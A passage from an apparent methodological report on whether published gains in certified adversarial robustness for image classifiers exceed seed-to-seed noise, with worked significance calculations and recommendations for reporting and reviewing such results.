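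On MNIST at radius 0.3, CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error from a published 8.21% to 7.02%, a gain of 1.19 points. Among the ten small designs, the median standard deviation is 0.15 points, which gives a threshold of about 0.4, and the highest is 0.6, which gives a threshold of about 1.7 (own arithmetic). The gain is probably real if the large network's results varied as little as those of a typical small one, but it could be due to chance if they varied as much as those of the noisiest.

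### SmoothAdv and the best of many networks

Salman and colleagues' method, SmoothAdv, trains networks for randomized smoothing, where a vote over many noisy copies of an input determines the certificate. It searches for an input that lowers the correct class's average probability over such copies, whereas an ordinary attack searches for an input that the network misclassifies. SmoothAdv then adds noise to the input it finds and trains the network on the result.

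The listed gain of 4.4 points is the difference between SmoothAdv's 68.2% certified accuracy and the 63.8 ± 0.5% from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255. Smoothing certifies an L2 radius, so Salman and colleagues had to convert it to an L∞ radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 2/255 produces a change with an L2 length of at most √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.435. A certificate for an L2 radius of 0.435 therefore also covers the L∞ radius of 2/255.

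Only the baseline has a reported spread, ±0.5, and the table gives no definition for it. If it is a standard deviation across seeds and also applies to SmoothAdv, the single-run threshold is about 1.4 points, and the gain is far above that.

However, the 68.2% comes from the network that scored best on the test images at this radius, out of all those Salman and colleagues trained. Their main CIFAR-10 grid has 640 combinations of settings. If they had trained all 640 and all were equally good apart from noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would score about 1.6 points above the average (own arithmetic). That would leave a gain of about 2.8 points, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the result.

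Extra data may explain more of the gain. The best SmoothAdv networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone certified 73% of the images at L2 radius 0.25 and 58% at 0.5. Linear interpolation gives about 62% at 0.435, slightly below the baseline. Networks that first trained on ImageNet, used unlabelled images, or did both reach about 67 to 68% by the same method (own arithmetic). The network with 68.2% therefore probably used extra data. This does not in itself make the comparison unfair, because Carmon and colleagues also used unlabelled images. But if the winning network had ImageNet training as well, the gain would come from SmoothAdv and the ImageNet training together.

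Le and Cao's entry also leaves out a larger gain, the 8.2-point improvement that Salman and colleagues claim on ImageNet at an L∞ radius of 1/255. Including it would not have changed Le and Cao's significance test, because 8.5 points would still be the second-largest gain in the survey.

The SmoothAdv paper's main claims are about the L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, without extra data, its certified accuracy is 11 to 16 points higher than that of the earlier smoothing method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, depending on the radius. A single-run gain of 11 points is significant unless the seed noise exceeds about 4 points (own calculation). Noise that large seems unlikely given the ±0.5 for Carmon and colleagues' smoothing result, although they used a different training method. On ImageNet, the gains are 7 to 11 points, but the test set has only 500 images. The smallest gain is 35 images, or about 2.2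 standard errors even if the two methods are treated as tested on separate images. This supports the claim that the SmoothAdv network is better than the earlier one, but without repeated runs it does not show that the method itself gains seven points.

### The other nine papers

The survey lists a gain of 7.26 points for Müller and colleagues' SABR. It does not match any difference in CTBENCH between SABR's published scores and those of IBP or CROWN-IBP, so the baseline must be something else. But the gain is more than five times the highest single-run threshold in any CTBENCH setting. If the comparison was between IBP-based networks in one of those settings, seed noise can't explain the gain.

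No comparable noise figures exist for the other eight papers. Five of them propose Lipschitz-bounded networks:

- Bohang Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness Using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*
- Bohang Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*
- Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*
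- Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*
- Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*

The remaining three papers use different approaches. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) trains with bounds tighter than interval bounds. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) is about certificates for randomized smoothing. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) adds artificial images to the training set.

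| Paper | Listed gain (%) | Run-to-run spread | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (CROWN-IBP) | 9.85 | Five runs, on MNIST only | Real in 2019, much smaller against later IBP |
| Salman and colleagues (SmoothAdv) | 4.4 | For the baseline only | Probably above noise, but extra data may have contributed |
| Müller and colleagues (SABR) | 7.26 | None, according to Le and Cao | Above noise if the baseline is IBP-based |
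| Balunović and Vechev | 6.5 | None, according to Le and Cao | Cannot be judged |
| Bohang Zhang, Cai and colleagues | 2.04 | None, according to Le and Cao | Cannot be judged |
| Bohang Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 4.64 | None, according to Le and Cao | Cannot be judged |
| Cullen and colleagues | 5 | None, according to Le and Cao | Cannot be judged |
| Hu, Leino and colleagues | 8.5 | None, according to Le and Cao | Cannot be judged |
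| Altstidl and colleagues | 3.95 | None, according to Le and Cao | Cannot be judged |
| Lai and colleagues | 2.7 | None, according to Le and Cao | Cannot be judged |
| Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (LipNeXt) | 8 | None, according to Le and Cao | Cannot be judged |

When Le and Cao list a paper as reporting no spread, they may be wrong, since they overlooked the CROWN-IBP figures, which were in an appendix.

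"Cannot be judged" means that nobody can say how often two seeds of the same method would differ by as much as the gain, not that the gain is doubtful. Neither Le and Cao's noise figures nor those from CTBENCH can supply that frequency, because they come from other kinds of training.

One can still calculate how steady a method would have to be. If a listed gain is in certified accuracy and comes from single runs, it is significant only if the seed standard deviation is below the gain divided by 2.77. For the five Lipschitz papers, that gives the following limits (own arithmetic):

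| Listed gain (points) | Largest seed standard deviation at which the gain is significant |
|---|---|
| 2.04 | 0.74 |
| 2.7 | 0.97 |
| 4.64 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 2.89 |
| 8.5 | 3.07 |

A few extra runs could settle whether the larger gains exceed seed noise. If five runs of a Lipschitz-bounded network have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation could be as high as 2.9 points, just low enough for a gain of 8.5 points to be significant. For a gain of 2.04 points, the five runs would need a standard deviation of about 0.25 or less (own arithmetic). Training these networks repeatedly can be an obstacle, though certifying them is less of one than it is for IBP-based methods. LipNeXt has versions with more than a billion parameters, and training those five times would be expensive.

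### SmoothAdv against Consistency

Papers on smoothing often report the average certified radius instead of certified accuracy at a fixed radius. The average certified radius is the mean, over all test images, of the largest radius the method can certify, with misclassified images counted as zero.

A published comparison over five seeds gives SmoothAdv an average certified radius of 0.7009 ± 0.0145. Consistency, a later method that penalises a network for giving different predictions on noisy copies of the same image, has 0.7170 ± 0.0034. Welch's test gives the following result (own arithmetic):

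1. The difference is 0.7170 − 0.7009 = 0.0161.
2. Its standard error is √(0.0145²/5 + 0.0034²/5), or about 0.0067.
3. t is 0.0161/0.0067, or about 2.4.
4. The degrees of freedom are about 4.4, so the critical value is about 2.67.
5. The 95% interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.034, and the p-value is about 0.07.

The gain narrowly misses significance under Welch's t-test, which is the better choice here because it doesn't assume equal variances. SmoothAdv's standard deviation is more than four times Consistency's, and a ratio that large would occur in only about one in 60 comparisons if the two methods were equally noisy. A t-test that assumes equal variances would find the gain significant, with a p-value of about 0.04.

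The difference in spread may matter more to a user than the difference in means. Someone who trains only one network is more likely to get a typical result with Consistency, although five runs give only a rough estimate of either spread. If the true gain is 0.0161, eight or nine runs of each method would have about an 80% chance of confirming it (own arithmetic).

### What the average certified radius rewards

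Even a significant gain in average certified radius might not mean that a network is more robust. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can reach an arbitrarily high score. They also show that the metric depends heavily on images that are easy to classify, and that training methods that raise it tend to make networks less robust on hard images. They recommend that researchers stop using the metric.

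A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "cat" illustrates the first problem. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right on a tenth of the images, and noise never changes its answer. With 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on its probability of answering "cat" is about 99.993%. This gives each cat image a certified radius of 3.81 × s, where s is the standard deviation of the added noise. Misclassified images count as zero, so the average over all images is 0.38 × s. With s = 2, the average certified radius is 0.76, higher than that of either SmoothAdv or Consistency (own arithmetic).

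The second problem is that the radius, s × Φ⁻¹(share), rises steeply as the winning share approaches 100%. The table shows how much an image's radius grows as its share of correct votes increases. These figures were calculated for this report and ignore sampling error.

| Change in the share of correct votes | Increase in certified radius |
|---|---|
| 40% to 49% | 0 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.25 × s |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.76 × s |

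Improving an image that is already almost certain therefore adds three times as much as moving a borderline image from 50 to 60%. Moving an image from 40 to 49% adds nothing, although the image is then nearly certifiable. A training method can raise the average by improving results on easy images, even if it fails on hard ones.

Consistency's lead of 0.0161 over SmoothAdv could therefore mean that the radius grew by 0.0161 on every image, or that it grew by 0.8 on 2% of them. In the second case, certified accuracy at a small radius might not have changed. Measuring certified accuracy at several fixed radii over the same five seeds would distinguish the two cases.

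Mao and colleagues suspect that smoothing papers have the same problem they found in IBP-based training. These papers differ in architecture, training procedure, settings and the noise used for certification, and nobody has yet re-tuned the main smoothing methods in a single code base. Consistency's lead could therefore shrink or grow with better settings, as happened with the leads over IBP.

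## What to report

For eight of the eleven papers in Le and Cao's survey, nobody can tell whether the reported gain exceeds seed noise. A few extra numbers in each results table would let readers check.

### What a results table needs

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of runs, including failed and discarded ones | To turn a standard deviation into an interval, and to allow for picking the best run |
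| What changed between runs (initial weights, data order, image changes, attack starting points) | A spread from only some of these may be too small |
| Mean and standard deviation of certified and natural accuracy, with every run's score in an appendix | Single scores reveal outliers and allow a paired test |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference from the baseline | The claim is about the difference |
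| Number of test inputs and how the authors chose them | To work out the test-set error |
| Verifier, time limit per input and hardware | A longer limit or a faster card raises the score |
| Number and range of settings tried for each method | To see whether the baseline had a fair chance |
| Data used to choose the settings | Tuning on the test images inflates the score |

Authors often leave out the last two rows. Kaulen and colleagues report that in most papers on certified training, the authors don't disclose what they tuned for or how. Tuning also adds noise. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each of three common search methods, holding every other random choice fixed. On average, the final scores varied about as much as they did when only the initial weights changed.

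Conferences have asked for this information before. ICML's 2022 *Paper Writing Best Practices* advises authors to state the number and range of values they tried for each setting and how they chose the final one. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language processing conference, asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

### Plus or minus what?

A "±" can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks averaged 54.3% certified robustness at radius 0.007. Mao and colleagues' three MTL-IBP networks averaged 64.00% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The table shows what could follow the "±" in each case, in percentage points. The standard errors and intervals are my own calculations.

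| Meaning of "±" | Ten MNIST networks | Three MTL-IBP networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 28.9 | 0.37 |
| Standard error | 9.1 | 0.21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 20.7 | 0.92 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the standard deviation with ten runs but two and a half times as wide with three, so a reader can't guess which interpretation is the cautious one.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tells authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, which sources of variation it covers, and how they calculated it. It also recommends reporting a "2-sigma" bar rather than claiming a 96% interval when nobody has checked that the errors follow a bell curve. That is sensible with many runs, but with only three, a bar of two standard errors contains the true mean only about 82% of the time, even if the scores follow a bell curve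 (own arithmetic).

### A single-run claim, rewritten

Here is an invented claim of the usual kind:

> Our method sets a new state of the art on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with 64.9% certified accuracy, 0.8 points above the baseline.

Suppose that the authors then train each method five times. The new method scores 64.9, 64.4, 64.7, 64.1 and 64.9%, and the baseline scores 64.1, 63.5, 64.4, 63.9 and 64.1%. They could now write:

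> On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (L∞, ε = 2/255), our method has a mean certified accuracy of 64.6% (standard deviation 0.35) and the baseline has 64.0% (0.33), over five runs each. The gain is 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.1 (Welch's t-test). Mean natural accuracy is 78.9% (0.40) for our method and 79.0% (0.30) for the baseline. Each run had new initial weights, data order, image augmentation and attack starting points, and no run failed. We trained both methods with the same code and tried 60 hyperparameter settings for each. We chose the settings on 10,000 held-out training images, then retrained on the full training set. We verified the networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image on the graphics card described in the appendix.

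The reported gain is smaller than in the first version and might be as small as a tenth of a point, but it now describes the method, and a reader can check it.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Many readers judge a gain by whether the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. In the invented example, the interval for the new method's mean runs from 64.2 to 65.0%, and the baseline's from 63.6 to 64.4%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference in means excludes zero.

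Two means can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. If each mean has a standard error of s, each interval extends 1.96s from its mean, so the intervals separate only when the means are 3.92s apart. But the difference has a standard error of √2 × s, so it is significant at the 5% level once the means are 2.77s apart. Requiring the intervals to separate therefore means testing at roughly the 0.6% level. Bars of one standard error are too lenient, since those of two equally good methods would separate about 16% of the time. These figures are this report's own arithmetic and assume that s is known.

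Interval overlap is an even worse guide when both methods share test images or seeds. Separate intervals don't account for the variation the two scores share, so the table should include an interval for the difference.

### Test inputs can't stand in for seeds

An interval computed from the test images takes no extra training, but it describes only one network and leaves out variation between seeds. If one of Le and Cao's MNIST networks had certificates on 54 of its 100 images, the interval would run from about 44 to 64% (own arithmetic), but Le and Cao found a gap of 83 points between their best and worst seeds.

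An interval over seeds has the opposite gap. It omits test-set error, because every run is evaluated on the same images. Extending the rewritten claim to new photographs would require adding that error. With an invented test-set standard error of 0.3 points for the average gain, the interval would widen to roughly −0.1 to 1.3, and the gain would no longer be significant (own arithmetic). The rewritten claim is therefore limited to the named images.

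### Choices for a small budget

The easiest option is to make a narrower claim, such as "This network has certificates on 64.9% of the test images", which needs no second training run. NeurIPS lists having only a few runs among the limitations that authors should discuss, and says it will tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

Releasing the trained networks takes little extra effort and lets readers run McNemar's test. Releasing the network from every seed also lets someone with more computing time finish the verification later.

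A group can also run many seeds in a small setting. Ten runs on MNIST at 0.1 take a day or two and can show convincingly that a method is better there. They don't measure the noise on CIFAR-10, so this option suits a paper whose main claim is about an idea rather than a record result. In any setting, it makes sense to vary every source of randomness in each run. Ideally, a group would also repeat the tuning for every run. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and then varying as much as possible comes closer to that ideal than varying less does, and takes 51 times less computation than the ideal.

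A fourth option is to check every seed with a fast, incomplete verifier and only a few with the full one, much as Kaulen and colleagues did when tuning. The fast score is a valid result in itself, since each of its proofs holds and the full score can only be higher. To estimate the full mean, authors can fit a line between the two scores and use it to correct for the seeds without full verification. If N seeds have a fast score, n of them also have a full score, and the two scores have correlation ρ, the estimate is worth about

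n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

fully verified runs. With ten fast scores and three full ones, a correlation of 0.98 makes the three runs worth about nine. A correlation of 0.33 makes them worth 3.2, hardly better than ignoring the fast scores (own arithmetic, assuming that the slope of the line is already known).

Kaulen and colleagues found those two correlations for MTL-IBP at 8/255 and 2/255. They are rank correlations between different settings, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation between seeds. If it is similar, the shortcut works well at 8/255 but fails at 2/255, where the saving would matter most.

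Verifying a random subset of the images doesn't solve this either. With 1,000 images, the difference between two networks at 2/255 has a test-set standard error of about 1.2 points, three times the seed noise to be measured (own arithmetic).

### Would a rule on seeds price out small groups?

Requiring five runs per method in every paper would badly hurt groups with little hardware. At 2/255, the runs could take weeks on a single graphics card, which might keep a student with only one card from ever publishing a good idea. A large laboratory would barely notice the extra computation.

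However, accepting small single-run gains hurts small groups too. A lucky score becomes the score everyone else has to beat, and a group that can afford only one run is least likely to beat it.

The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the claimed gain. Where someone has already measured the noise, as for IBP-based training, a gain of five points at 2/255 is convincing after one run of each method, while a gain of half a point takes about twelve runs of each. A fair rule would therefore require every paper to state its number of runs and a noise figure, either measured or taken from earlier work, and would require repeats only for claims that need them. Benchmark maintainers could do some of the runs themselves by publishing baselines with ten or twenty seeds. The objection is strongest for a new family of methods, which has no earlier noise figure to use. Five runs of a smaller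 version of the network would at least give a first estimate.

Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, objects to detailed statistical rules more generally. He has little against the single question NeurIPS asked in 2021, which was whether authors reported error bars, for instance over random seeds. He thinks it useful to know whether a result is stable, as in training a classifier, or wildly variable, as in some reinforcement learning. He calls the longer wording introduced in 2023 "statistics creep". Certified training doesn't fit this division well, because its results are stable to about half a point, but so many claimed gains are that size that a yes-or-no answer about error bars isn't enough.

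### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules of the three largest machine-learning conferences. In 2026 it rejects without review any paper that lacks its checklist. One checklist question is whether the paper gives error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind its main claims. Authors may answer "No" if they justify it, and NeurIPS gives the amount of computation required as an example of a good reason, as it did in the original checklist.

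Researchers can honestly answer "Yes" to NeurIPS's question about error bars without showing that a gain in certified robustness exceeds seed noise. An interval over test images counts as an error bar, and NeurIPS doesn't set a minimum number of runs or ask for an interval for the difference. Its 2026 guidelines tell reviewers to consider whether experiments support the claims, but don't mention seeds. The paper template does say that experiments critical to the main claims don't belong in an appendix, which is a useful rule because Le and Cao missed CROWN-IBP's repeated runs there.

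The other two conferences ask for less:

- ICML's 2024 guidelines asked authors whether they reported error bars over random seeds. Its 2026 author instructions mention neither, though they say that reproducibility and available code count in the decision. ICML's reviewers rate soundness from 1 to 4 and consider whether the experiments are well designed.
- ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI for 2027, and only recommends one on reproducibility. That statement is a paragraph pointing to the parts of the paper that would help someone repeat the work. ICLR's 2026 guide recommended the same paragraph.

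AISTATS, a smaller conference on machine learning and statistics, ties a paper's rating to the evidence for its gains. Its 2026 review form lists well-supported improvements with suitable baselines and statistics as an example of a significant contribution, and gains without such baselines and statistics as an example of a "somewhat significant" one.

NeurIPS is also piloting an official track for reproducibility studies in 2026, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. A study that retrains a Lipschitz-bounded network with five or ten seeds would suit the track well and would provide an estimate of seed noise, which the field lacks.

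### Claimed gains in other fields

Bouthillier and colleagues did a similar check on ordinary machine-learning benchmarks in 2021. They ordered published results from a public leaderboard site by date and marked each one as likely or unlikely to be a significant improvement on the previous best. The noise was about as large as the individual steps. Like Le and Cao, they estimated the noise from their own networks, but they trained those networks for the score they were comparing. That makes the estimate safer to apply to the published results, though differences in architecture could still matter.

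The gap between the best and worst of many seeds overstates the noise in a comparison of two ordinary runs. Le and Cao cite Picard's finding that 50 ImageNet networks differing only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.1 points in accuracy, with 0.5 points between the best and the worst. Many researchers would call half a point significant, but a gap of about that size is expected here because the extremes of 50 runs usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Two ordinary runs would differ by more than 0.28 points only 5% of the time, so a half-point gain between them would be good evidence. Seed noise explains such a gain only if someone picked the seeds (own arithmetic).

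### A reading procedure for reviewers

1. Decide whether the claim is about one network or a training method, and whether it covers the standard test images or new ones.
2. Recompute the gain against the best baseline with the same dataset, norm, radius, verifier and time limit. Check whether natural accuracy fell.
3. Find the seed standard deviation σ, from the paper if it has enough runs and otherwise from a benchmark of closely related methods.
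4. With n runs of each method, compare the gain with 2.8σ/√n. Add a margin if σ itself is uncertain.
5. Look for signs of selection, such as a "best" score, a baseline copied from an older paper, or settings chosen on the test images.
6. If the gain fails, ask for a narrower claim or for more runs, whichever is realistic.

For the invented claim at 2/255, σ is about 0.42. The single-run gain of 0.8 points is below its threshold of 1.2, while the five-run gain of 0.6 points is just above its threshold of 0.52 (my arithmetic).

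The revision period limits how many runs a reviewer can realistically request. ICLR lets authors revise their 2027 submissions from 29 October to 11 November 2026. In that time, one graphics card can complete about fourteen runs of MTL-IBP at 8/255, but only three at 2/255 (own arithmetic). A reviewer who wants more than three runs at 2/255 should instead ask the authors to weaken their claim.
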